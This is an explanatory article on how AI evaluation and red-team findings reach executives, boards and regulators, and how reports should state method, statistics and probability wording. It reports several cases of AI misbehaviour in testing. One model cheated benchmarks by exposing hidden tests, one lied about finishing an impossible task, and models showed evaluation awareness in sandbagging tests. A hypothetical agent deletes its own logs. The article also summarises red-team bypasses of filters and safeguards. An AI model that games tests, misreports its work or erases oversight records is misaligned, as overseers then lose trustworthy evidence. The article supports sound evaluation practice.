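# Presenting AI evaluation and red-team findings to decision-makers

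## The people, documents and errors between a test and a decision

Presenting evaluation and red-team findings to decision-makers is the step between testing an AI system and deciding what to do with it. Developers, government institutes and independent firms run the tests. Many are evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do, tends to do, or does when someone tries to make it. Others are red-teaming, in which people or programs act as adversaries to find the system's failures. A tester who sees undesired behaviour writes it down. Someone else, such as a chief executive, a board of directors or a regulator, reads some version of that record and decides whether to release the system, hold it back or change it.

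Analysts and decision-makers need different things from the same test result. An "analyst" is anyone who runs a test, interprets it or writes it up, and a "decision-maker" is anyone with the authority to act on it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) makes a similar distinction for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It separates the engineers who check such an argument from the executive or regulator who makes the go/no-go decision. A "finding" is an observation from a test together with the claim an analyst draws from it. The observation and the claim can become separated as the finding passes from analysts to decision-makers.

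### One finding on its way up

In an invented example, a company is about to release a coding agent, an AI model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. A tester gives the agent the same server-maintenance job 200 times. In 3 runs, the agent deletes the log files in which the test software records the agent's actions.

The tester knows more about those 3 runs than anyone further up will, because she has the full transcripts. She can see that in one run the disk was almost full, so deleting files was a sensible way to make room, and that the other two show no such reason. How much of this reaches decision-makers depends partly on the form she fills in. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists what outside red-teamers commonly record: the prompt and the model's output, a category, a risk level on a scale such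 as low, medium or high, and notes on how they chose that level. If only the "medium" rating is passed on, without the notes, decision-makers won't learn that the disk was almost full in one run.

The report writer puts the deletions alongside other test results, gives their rate (1.5%) and perhaps the previous model's, and chooses how to word the finding. The writer could say that "the model deletes log files in some maintenance runs", which describes only what was observed. Saying that "the model removes evidence of its actions" would add a motive, for which two unexplained transcripts are weak evidence.

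An advisory group, such as a committee of senior safety staff, adds context about whether the finished product keeps a second copy of the logs out of the model's reach and how often customers will run the agent. At 10,000 runs a day, a rate of 1.5% would mean about 150 deletions daily. But the group can easily leave out the uncertainty. Three events in 200 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 4.3% (a 95% confidence interval), and that range doesn't account for any difference between the test and a customer's server. The group may also be in a hurry. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, calls for developers to state how long the relevant teams had to consider results before deployment, because in some past releases they had only hours or days.

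The finding then reaches the executive, who adds the launch date, the revenue, the competitors and the legal exposure. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* breaks the executive's problem into a list of possible actions, a value for each consequence, and a probability of each consequence given each action. The expected value of an action *a* is the sum, over all consequences *c*, of P(*c* | *a*) × V(*c*). The tester, however, measured how often the model deletes logs in one test environment. Using that rate to estimate the probability of harm after release takes a further argument about what a missing log could conceal and who would notice. If the report lacks that argument, the executive has to improvise it. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, call this the "decision-maker's dilemma", in which leaders must reinterpret abstract scores for the settings they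 oversee. Their white paper promotes their own testing programme as the remedy, so they have some interest in the problem looking large, but the log-deletion finding is an example of it.

Board members may see one paragraph about the agent among much other business, and the executive whose decision they oversee may have approved its wording. They can overrule that executive, and they remember what the company has promised. By the time the finding reaches them, "3 of 200" may have become "rare logging irregularities, with mitigations in place". An outside overseer, such as a regulator, can compare the agent with other companies' models and has no stake in the launch, but often has to rely on what the company sends. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company safety policies, gives a real example of who receives results. Under the Anthropic policy it graded,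 they went to staff, the board, a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, governments and the public. The public received summaries, as did staff with ordinary clearance, whose summaries left out the most sensitive material. Companies arrange these stages differently, and some merge them.

Analysts can prevent part of the loss by identifying the reader and the decision before they design the test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends this, and also recommends finding out, for instance, whether the decision-maker will treat the result as the sole ground for allowing deployment. If the executive had told the tester that any rate above 1% would hold the launch, 200 runs would have looked too few from the start, because the interval from 0.3% to 4.3% includes 1%.

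### Capability, tendency and safeguard

The log deletion is a finding about behavioural tendency, meaning what a system does in ordinary use without anyone pushing it. Ahmad and colleagues report a real case from red-teaming of GPT-4o's speech features, in which the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked. A capability finding concerns what a system can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. For example, scientists examined how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. A safeguard finding concerns whether the protections around a system work. Red-teamers working on OpenAI's DALL-E image generators found a class of "visual synonyms" that got past the filters against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before deployment.

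A result of "3 of 200" would mean something different in each case. Three correct weapon protocols in 200 attempts show that the model has the capability, and the 197 failures offer little reassurance, because a better prompt might turn many of them into successes. (Analysts call drawing out a model's strongest performance "elicitation".) Three successful attacks on a filter are more serious than the low rate suggests, since an attacker can reuse whichever attack worked. For a tendency, the rate itself is the main finding, and its usefulness depends on how closely the test resembles real use.

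Decision-makers can mistake one kind of result for another. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Dombrowski, Gleave and Cundy argue that developers should test a model both with and without its safeguards, and they found that leading companies rarely did both. A test without safeguards can make a well-protected product look alarming, while refusals from the protected version don't show what happens if the safeguards fail. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes a related distinction between testing a model's outputs and testing people who use the model. Correct virology answers show what the model can provide, but it takes a study with human participants to find out whether those answers help someone who already has a search engine.

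### Documents and decisions

Four kinds of document carry most findings.

| Document | Writer | Usual readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal memo | A tester or testing team | Advisory group, executive | One finding or a few, in detail, often before anyone has agreed what they mean |
| System card | The developer, when it publishes a model | Customers, researchers, officials, journalists | The model's tests, safeguards and known limits |
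| Risk report | The developer, periodically | Board, overseers, the public | An overall judgement of the risks of its models, with its reasons for proceeding |
| External evaluator's report | A government institute or independent firm | The developer, governments, sometimes the public | Results from outside the company, within the access and time that the evaluator had |

The timing of a report matters as much as its content. A system card comes out with the model, so it describes a decision the developer's own executive has already made, but it may be the first evidence a customer or regulator receives. An external report can change the release if the evaluator gets access early enough. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that AISI, a British government institute now called the AI Security Institute, wanted a version of the model without its trained refusals, the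 ability to switch safeguards off, and enough time to test, check the results and report back before deployment. AISI also declined to act as a certifier because it considered the science too young for anyone to give confident assurance that a system is safe. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on interviews with evaluators, a developer's employee and a government official, proposes that evaluation reports also give the evaluators' identity, resources and possible conflicts of interest.

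The reader can respond to these findings in several ways. For the log-deleting agent, *release* means shipping it as it stands. To *restrict* it, the company could remove its permission to alter log files, or sell it only to a few customers under close monitoring. To *retrain* it is to try to remove the behaviour itself, then test again. A *pause* stops the launch, or further training, until someone understands the two unexplained runs. *Disclosure* to a regulator, customers or the public can accompany any of the others. The reporting template in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has a field for which decisions the results inform and which outcomes would trigger which action. AISI wanted to go further and define in advance which results count as crossing a threshold. A company that sets its threshold before the test has less room to dispute the result afterwards.

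Ahmad and colleagues describe how, after a red-teaming campaign, OpenAI's staff work out which examples fall under an existing policy and whether they violate it. If no policy applies, the staff must decide whether to write one or to change the behaviour they want from the model.

### Errors in the test and errors in the reader

A test can fail by not flagging a real problem (a miss) or by flagging a problem that does not exist (a false alarm). The finding would have been a false alarm if all three deletions had been sensible housekeeping on a full disk. A clean result would have been a miss if the agent deleted logs only on kinds of server that the tester never set up, or if it behaved well because it recognised the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

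The order of testing can make a miss more serious. AISI described a tiered system in which quick automated tests come first and a worrying result triggers slower work by experts, lasting up to several weeks. It listed misses (false negatives) in the quick tests among the open problems. A miss in the first tier may mean that no expert ever investigates, while a false alarm there takes up some expert time.

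The reader's errors are separate from the test's. Over-reliance is giving a test result more weight than its validity supports, whether the result reassures or alarms. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, describes a common cause, in which companies test models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then make sweeping claims about "reasoning" or "understanding" that give policymakers a misleading picture. Under-reaction is responding to a warning less than its evidence and stakes justify. Both errors are judged by what the evidence supported at the time, so an executive who approves the agent despite a warning may have under-reacted even if no trouble follows, and delaying it for a false alarm may have been a good decision.

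Research on alarms describes what readers do more precisely. Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguished two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. His earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had pointed to them as two possible dimensions of trust. *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to take the action that an alert cues. Reliance is the tendency to refrain from acting as long as no alert comes. For example, a cockpit light may warn of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot complies with the light by responding when it comes on, and relies on it by doing nothing about ice because it is dark.

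Researchers can measure compliance and reliance without knowing what the person felt. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* recommends the two terms because they name observable behaviour and leave its cause open. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, participants judged cases first unaided and then with red or green cues from an automated system. Compliance is measured by how far a red cue shifts a person's criterion, and reliance by how far a green cue shifts it. The criterion, *c*, comes from signal detection theory and is roughly the amount of evidence the person needs before declaring a problem. The standard formula is *c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)], where *H* is the share of real problems the person flags, *F* is the share of harmless cases they flag, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve.

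The same reader can under-react to warnings and over-rely on clean results, because the two errors depend on different properties of the test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that analysts check 100 suspicious behaviours, of which 10 are dangerous. The test flags 5 of those 10, and also 15 of the 90 harmless ones. Only 5 of the 20 flags are genuine, and an executive who has sat through several false alarms may start to discount them all. Meanwhile, 75 of the 80 unflagged behaviours are harmless, so the executive comes to trust clean results. If the executive ignores the flags and trusts the clean results, all 10 dangerous behaviours get through, even though the test flagged half of them.

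The evidence is mixed on how strongly false alarms reduce compliance. In the second experiment of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warning cues whether reliability was high or low. The paper also cites simulator studies in which more false alarms reduced compliance and others in which compliance hardly changed. The effect sizes measured in cockpits and cars do not carry over to AI test reports, because a pilot has seconds to respond to a light with two states, whereas a report's readers may have days to consider an argument. The distinction between compliance and reliance is still useful for describing how those readers behave.

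### Three kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence on how decision-makers use findings comes from studies of AI reports. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) asked 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public to write emails for or against two hypothetical supermarket systems, using either a short card or a full report. Two of the researchers scored the emails out of 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. Compliance experts averaged 3.59 with the card and 2.31 with the report, and they finished about two and a half minutes sooner with the card. The scores rewarded specific, well-argued advice in either direction, so they do not show whether the card led to better decisions. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) had 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals choose between two AI models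 before and after reading about the risks. Their confidence fell after reading, significantly among developers and media professionals. The researchers had picked models of similar quality, so this study had no right answer to score either.

Neither study involved people with authority over the release of a frontier model. Searches have turned up no experiment in which executives or officials read a real AI test report and then made a decision, though one may exist. *The Impact of AI Risk Scores on Business Managers' Ethical Decision-Making* comes somewhat closer, but it concerns risk scores, which are summary numbers that leave out most of what a test report contains. Interview studies are closer to daily work. The practitioners in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) evaluated AI products for reasons ranging from refining the product to office politics, and one of their main difficulties,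 reflected in the study's title, was getting from a result to an action.

Studies in other fields have recruited senior people. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment with policymakers, which varied several features of a proposal at once to estimate the weight of each. Effect size, local context and feasibility influenced their recommendations most. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which 115 financial executives weighed an auditor's estimate of the value of a fictitious company's patent. Of these executives, 62% were chief executives, chief financial officers or controllers. These studies don't show whether someone who weighs a patent valuation in a certain way would treat a finding that an AI agent deleted logs the same way.

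The remaining evidence comes from documented cases at AI companies. Unlike the experiments, these cases involve an actual model, a launch date, and people whose jobs depend on the outcome. But they have no comparison group, so nobody can tell what the same executive would have done with a clearer report. Outsiders also mostly learn of the cases that companies chose to publish or that staff made public.

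## What a report must state for a finding to be interpretable

In the invented example, the finding that "the model deletes log files in 1.5% of maintenance runs" depends on choices the tester made. She picked a version of the agent, a maintenance job, a set of tools and a time limit, and she decided what would count as a deletion. With different choices, she might have counted no deletions, or twenty. A reader who doesn't know her choices can't tell how far the 1.5% applies to the product the company is about to sell.

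OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives some of the most detailed recent advice on what to state. It recommends that evaluators report the result, the claim they set up the test to support, and their evidence that the result is valid. OpenAI has a stake in how evaluators do this because outsiders evaluate its models. It asks evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding agent, and warns that a safeguard test with too large a budget can overstate a problem. But most of the advice would raise measured capabilities. Higher scores can oblige a company to add safeguards, though they can also help it market the product.

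### The claim and the system

The playbook covers claims about capabilities, claims about safeguards, and comparisons of systems under equal conditions. To compare two models fairly, an evaluator gives both the same tasks, scoring and budget. This setup may understate what either model can do for a user who builds better tools around it.

The log deletion is a finding about a tendency, and OpenAI leaves open in a footnote how outside evaluators should test claims about misalignment or "propensity". Extending the playbook to such claims isn't straightforward, because pushing the model harder generally improves a capability test but changes the behaviour that a tendency test is meant to study. If the tester warned the agent that a full disk would get it shut down, she would probably see more deletions and learn less about ordinary maintenance. Her report therefore has to state how much pressure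 the test applied and how often customers would apply the same, though the playbook has no rule for how much pressure is right.

A report must identify the whole system tested, because an agent's performance depends on its harness as well as its model. The harness is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control software that lets the model carry out a task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state whether they tested the exact version they released and which safeguards were active. For full credit, developers who tested only an earlier version must also estimate how its capabilities differ from the released version's.

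Two figures for GPT-5.5 show why a report must state which model version and tasks were tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals of their own), checked the models' reasoning for signs that the models suspected their alignment was being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports Apollo's figure as 22.1% of samples. Forkast, a news site, reports 43% for a GPT-5.5 "checkpoint", a version saved during training, and 16% for the later GPT-5.6 Sol. The two GPT-5.5 figures may come from different checkpoints or different sets of tasks. Without knowing which, a reader can't tell whether the drop to 16% was about a quarter or more than 60%.

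The tested version can also differ from the launched one by accident. AISI's red-teamers spent six hours building an attack that made GPT-5.5 produce forbidden material for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but its system card says AISI couldn't verify the final ones because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. The claim that the launch safeguards blocked the serious attacks rests on other red-teaming campaigns.

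Even an exact description of the model may not be enough to interpret a finding. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most AI red-teaming tests the model alone and overlooks failures that arise between models, users and their surroundings. If the finished coding agent comes with a second copy of the logs and the tester ran it without one, she should say so in her report.

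### The task and the instructions

A score is hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know what the model had to do. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 includes a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that Anthropic gave no sample question, so readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. A single question with the dangerous details blacked out would have helped.

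In red-teaming, the instructions to the attackers are part of the task. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these instructions matter, using AI models as the attackers. A model rewrote the instructions from each of five real exercises for three domains of harm (autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. The vaguest sets named only a domain, such as physical harm, while the most specific named a single harm, such as step-by-step instructions for making ricin. For each set, an attacking model wrote 100 attacks and tried them on five target models, and another model judged which ones succeeded.

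More specific instructions raised attack success in one domain and lowered it in the others. For psychological harm, attacks succeeded 20.7% of the time with the vaguest instructions, 16.0% at the middle level and 22.7% with the most specific. For physical harm, the rate fell from 14.6% to 12.5%. On the most heavily guarded target, naming a severe physical danger seemed to trigger refusals that a vaguer request avoided. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. Instructions that defined harm explicitly were less successful than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%).

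The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence, because these features came with the five original texts, and other differences between the texts could explain them. No people took part, so the size of the effect among human red-teamers is unknown, but Feffer and colleagues found the same main patterns when a stronger model wrote the attacks. They also estimate that a typical change of harm domain shifts the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a change of target model. Some of that is unsurprising, since asking for a different harm amounts to running a different test. A low count of physical harms therefore partly reflects what the red-teamers were looking for, and a harm may be absent from the report only because the instructions never mentioned it. If the full instructions are too dangerous to publish, the report can still describe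 their length, examples, definitions and limits.

### Elicitation and budget

For a capability claim, the report has to show how hard the evaluators tried to get the best performance from the model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when its harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of earlier work as a task gets longer. An evaluator whose harness lacked it would have underestimated the model. Scores can also depend on the token limit (tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write). When AISI raised the limit in its cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. A score from such a test is a lower bound on the capability, and OpenAI recommends that reports call it one.

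The budget also changes what a low success rate means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt at an attack costs $5 and independently has a 2% chance of success. A success then takes an average of 1/0.02 = 50 attempts and costs $250, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI suggests reporting this expected cost where evaluators can measure success over repeated attempts. The figure is most useful when attackers can easily recognise a success. A hacker finds out at once whether an exploit works, but someone with 50 protocols for a pathogen may have no cheap way to find the one that works.

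Reports on safeguard tests must give the same detail about the attackers. In its attack on GPT-5.5, AISI used Codex to build a custom harness that kept the bypass in place across conversation turns. A finding that safeguards withstood red-teamers who typed prompts by hand doesn't extend to attackers with tools like AISI's.

### Scoring

One scoring decision can change a headline number more than twentyfold. In June, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and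 in another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) |
| Discard | About 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

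Each way of scoring the attempts that involved cheating has some merit. Counting them as failures enforces the rules of the test, but the model might have been able to complete some of those tasks without cheating, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding loopholes when the tasks were meant to measure software work. Discarding them, which looks neutral, leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative, and this helps explain the very wide interval.

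METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. An executive who saw only "11.3 hours" would miss the evidence behind that conclusion and see a number METR didn't rely on. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. According to METR, the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

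METR's earlier test of GPT-5.4 shows the same sensitivity on a smaller scale. The estimate was about 13 hours at first, then fell to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified successes that came from exploiting the test.

The answer format can have a similar effect. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave results from a virology troubleshooting test in which the model picked one answer per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggests no progress. Reed and colleagues compare this with a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The test's designers recommended the harder version after OpenAI's report came out.

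Readers also need something to compare a score with. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological results only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, which makes the model look better than it should on that test, but comparing it with experts is still far more informative about risk than comparing it only with earlier models.

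### Validity checks

OpenAI's playbook lists five things that can distort a score. Reward hacking is its term for getting credit through a shortcut, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Contamination, where the model saw the answers in training or can look them up, also inflates scores. Refusals lower scores, as do broken problems that no one could solve. Sandbagging is when a model underperforms on purpose. For each of these, a report should state how the evaluators looked for it, how many runs it affected and what they did with those runs.

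Apollo's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5 shows why a report should state, next to the score, how often the model suspected it was being tested. Apollo suggested to the model that high scores might lead developers to remove its abilities or block its release. In one task, the model had an incentive to score below 50% but still got 99.6% right. This result is less reassuring than the score alone suggests, because in 52% of the samples with the incentive, Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, and in some it explicitly named a "sandbagging/deception eval". The rate of such signs was 0% in an otherwise similar condition without the incentive.

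The signs of awareness appeared only where Apollo needed the model to believe the threat was real. The model may simply not sandbag, or it may have avoided sandbagging because it recognised the test. The 52% figure weakens the inference from good behaviour in the test to good behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't show that awareness changed the answers.

OpenAI's system card reports an exception to the otherwise low rates of deception. When Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, the model lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Apollo's *Scheming research*, a web page that lists its assessments, gives only the overall conclusion for GPT-5.5, that Apollo found no evidence of substantially elevated risk of catastrophic harm compared with the baseline models.

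Sometimes the checks reveal such serious problems with a test that the evaluator should give no verdict. Apollo Research declined to provide a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong that draws on Anthropic's system card, gives strong evaluation awareness as one of the reasons. Readers must be able to tell a missing verdict of this kind from a clean result.

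### From the test to real use

A clean result leaves room for a problem that the test was too small to catch, and for independent trials the size of that room is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent misbehaves with probability *p* in each run. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

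When a test finds no misbehaviour, the 95% upper limit on the misbehaviour rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the limit is 3/300, or about 1%. If customers then use the agent 10 million times, the test result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 100,000 cases of misbehaviour. Lowering the limit to 100 cases in 10 million uses would take about 300,000 clean runs.

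The calculation assumes the runs are independent. If the 300 runs consist of 10 prompts repeated 30 times each, and the prompt alone determines what the agent does, the tester has only 10 independent trials and the limit rises to about 26%. The calculation also assumes the scorer catches every case. If it catches only half of them, at random, the limit doubles to about 2%, or 200,000 cases.

The remaining two assumptions are that the test runs are a fair sample of what customers will do and that the model behaves the same way when it identifies the situation as a test. If either assumption is false, running the same test more times will not fix the problem. The rule of three also leaves out what readers had reason to believe before the test, which affects how much a clean result should change their beliefs.

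Developers can make the sample more realistic by drawing it from real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent user conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI notes that real traffic changes over time and that the full context of each conversation is hard to reconstruct. The method also misses agent failures that build up over many of the new model's own actions, because the model rewrites only one reply per conversation.

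A report can use a safety margin to allow for some of the remaining gap. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to include such margins when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, to account for limitations and uncertainties in the assessment (Apollo Research, 2026). If the executive in the log-deletion example will accept a rate of at most 1%, then 300 clean runs only just meet the limit and leave no margin for differences between the test server and a customer's.

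A report's final claim can be broader than its evidence. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026), an essay on the author's own website, examines how OpenAI rated GPT-4o's ability to persuade people. The headline rating was "Medium" risk, but text had only "marginally" crossed the threshold into medium, and voice was low risk. The headline rating would have misled a reader making a decision about the voice product.

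For the log-deleting agent, a claim close to the evidence might read: "In 200 runs of one server-maintenance job, the release version deleted its log files 3 times (1.5%; 95% interval 0.3% to 4.3%). The disk was nearly full in one of those runs; the other two deletions are unexplained. Testers did not try other kinds of server or check whether the agent recognised that it was being tested." From these few lines, an executive can see which further test to ask for.

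### What published reports leave out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* turns many of these requirements into a checklist of 28 criteria. They cover the threat, how the test was built and scored, elicitation, the model's performance, a human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

Under one of the standard's criteria, a report should state which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether the developer decided this before the test. In the standard's invented example, science undergraduates score about 60% on a multiple-choice test, and a lower score from the model is strong evidence that it lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score is only minor evidence of the skill and leads to further testing. Developers can leave dangerous details out of the public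 report if they show those details to an independent party who vouches for them. The standard covers only benchmark tests, and it grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it fully.

Reed and colleagues, who helped write the standard, applied it to the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which predate the standard and were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 items, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and seven were met by none. Those seven included sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. A developer could fix many of the gaps in its own report by copying its competitors. For example, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human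 scores without the intervals.

Public benchmark results usually omit settings needed to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings. The maximum length of the model's output was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 93.9%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database had reports from both the developer and an outside party. The outside reports included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' reports included 0.0%.

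A second source could make up for some of the missing detail, but 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had only one source. Where more than one organisation had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. The database draws on leaderboards, automatic converters and volunteers' contributions, so a setting missing from it may appear in a document it doesn't include. The percentages also describe public results, and the internal memos that executives read may be more complete.

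## How wording, numbers and layout change what readers conclude

An analyst can report every setting of a test and still give the executive a wrong idea of the result. The analyst can describe the log deletions as "rare", as 1.5% of runs or as 150 a day, and can put them at the top of a one-page summary or deep in a long document. Researchers have run experiments on most of these choices, but usually with intelligence assessments, climate reports, news articles or psychiatric cases. The work on layout did use documents about AI systems.

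### Words or numbers for a probability

In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior member of the board that produced it, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

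Ten years later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff used a similar phrase in a report to President Kennedy. They privately gave a plan to invade Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but wrote that it had "a fair chance" (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, 2018). The general who drafted the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable. Vague terms also lose information when nobody misreads them. When the same researchers rounded 888,328 forecasts of world events into a few broad categories, like those that probability words express, the forecasts became less accurate.

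The US intelligence community now gives its analysts a fixed vocabulary. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that is usually known as ICD 203, attaches a range to each term:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
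| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive also separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for the judgement is. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that deletions are very unlikely" would break this rule, and a hurried reader might take both "high confidence" and "very unlikely" as reassurance. The tester could instead write: "The agent deleted logs in 1.5% of runs. We have low confidence that this rate holds on customers' servers, because we tested only one kind."

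When an event can repeat, a writer who uses any of these probability terms has to say how many runs it covers. A 1.5% chance of a deletion per run falls under "almost no chance". But if the runs are independent, the chance of at least one deletion in 100 runs is 1 − 0.985^100, or about 78%, which is "likely". At 10,000 runs a day, at least one deletion is practically certain every day.

Readers don't always apply the definitions, even when they have them. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, gave people in 24 countries sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defines its probability terms. Readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. For example, they read "very likely", which the IPCC uses for probabilities above 90%, as weaker than that. Their estimates moved nearer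 to the intended ranges when the researchers printed the numbers beside the words in each sentence, and the pattern was stable across 17 languages.

It also helps to define probability terms based on evidence of what people take them to mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, made lists of terms this way, and readers understood them better than the lists that the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence were using. An AI company could run the same kind of study on its own executives, but printing the number next to the word is much cheaper.

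### Whether numbers make readers overconfident

Some officials resist using numbers to express likelihood because a figure can make a guess look like a measurement. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in two of its product lines in 1976, but in a 2015 memorandum it told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages for this purpose. If these officials are right, an executive who reads "65%" should be more willing to act than one who reads "likely".

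Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether people respond differently to probabilities given as words or as percentages. They used three fictional decisions: a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Respondents read one of the two formats, assigned at random, then rated on seven-point scales how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they supported waiting for more information. The main sample was 208 officials in a US military education programme, and 1,458 people recruited online also took part. Another 199 officials in a second programme read one version of the hostage scenario.

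Percentages did not make people readier to act than words did. Online, average support for acting was 0.45 points lower with percentages. In the second group of officials, it was 4.52 with percentages and 5.33 with words, while support for waiting was about a point higher with percentages (4.11 against 3.14). The evidence from the main sample of officials is much weaker, because their support for acting was only 0.10 points lower with percentages overall, which could easily be chance. In the middle version of the hostage scenario, however, it was 0.92 points lower.

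Precision may not explain the whole drop in support. The researchers translated "likely" as 65%, so anyone who normally reads "likely" as 75% also saw a less favorable estimate. Friedman and colleagues point out that more caution isn't always better, because sometimes the right choice is to act on incomplete information. For the log-deleting agent, though, waiting might mean an extra day of testing, and it is useful if a number prompts an executive to ask for that day.

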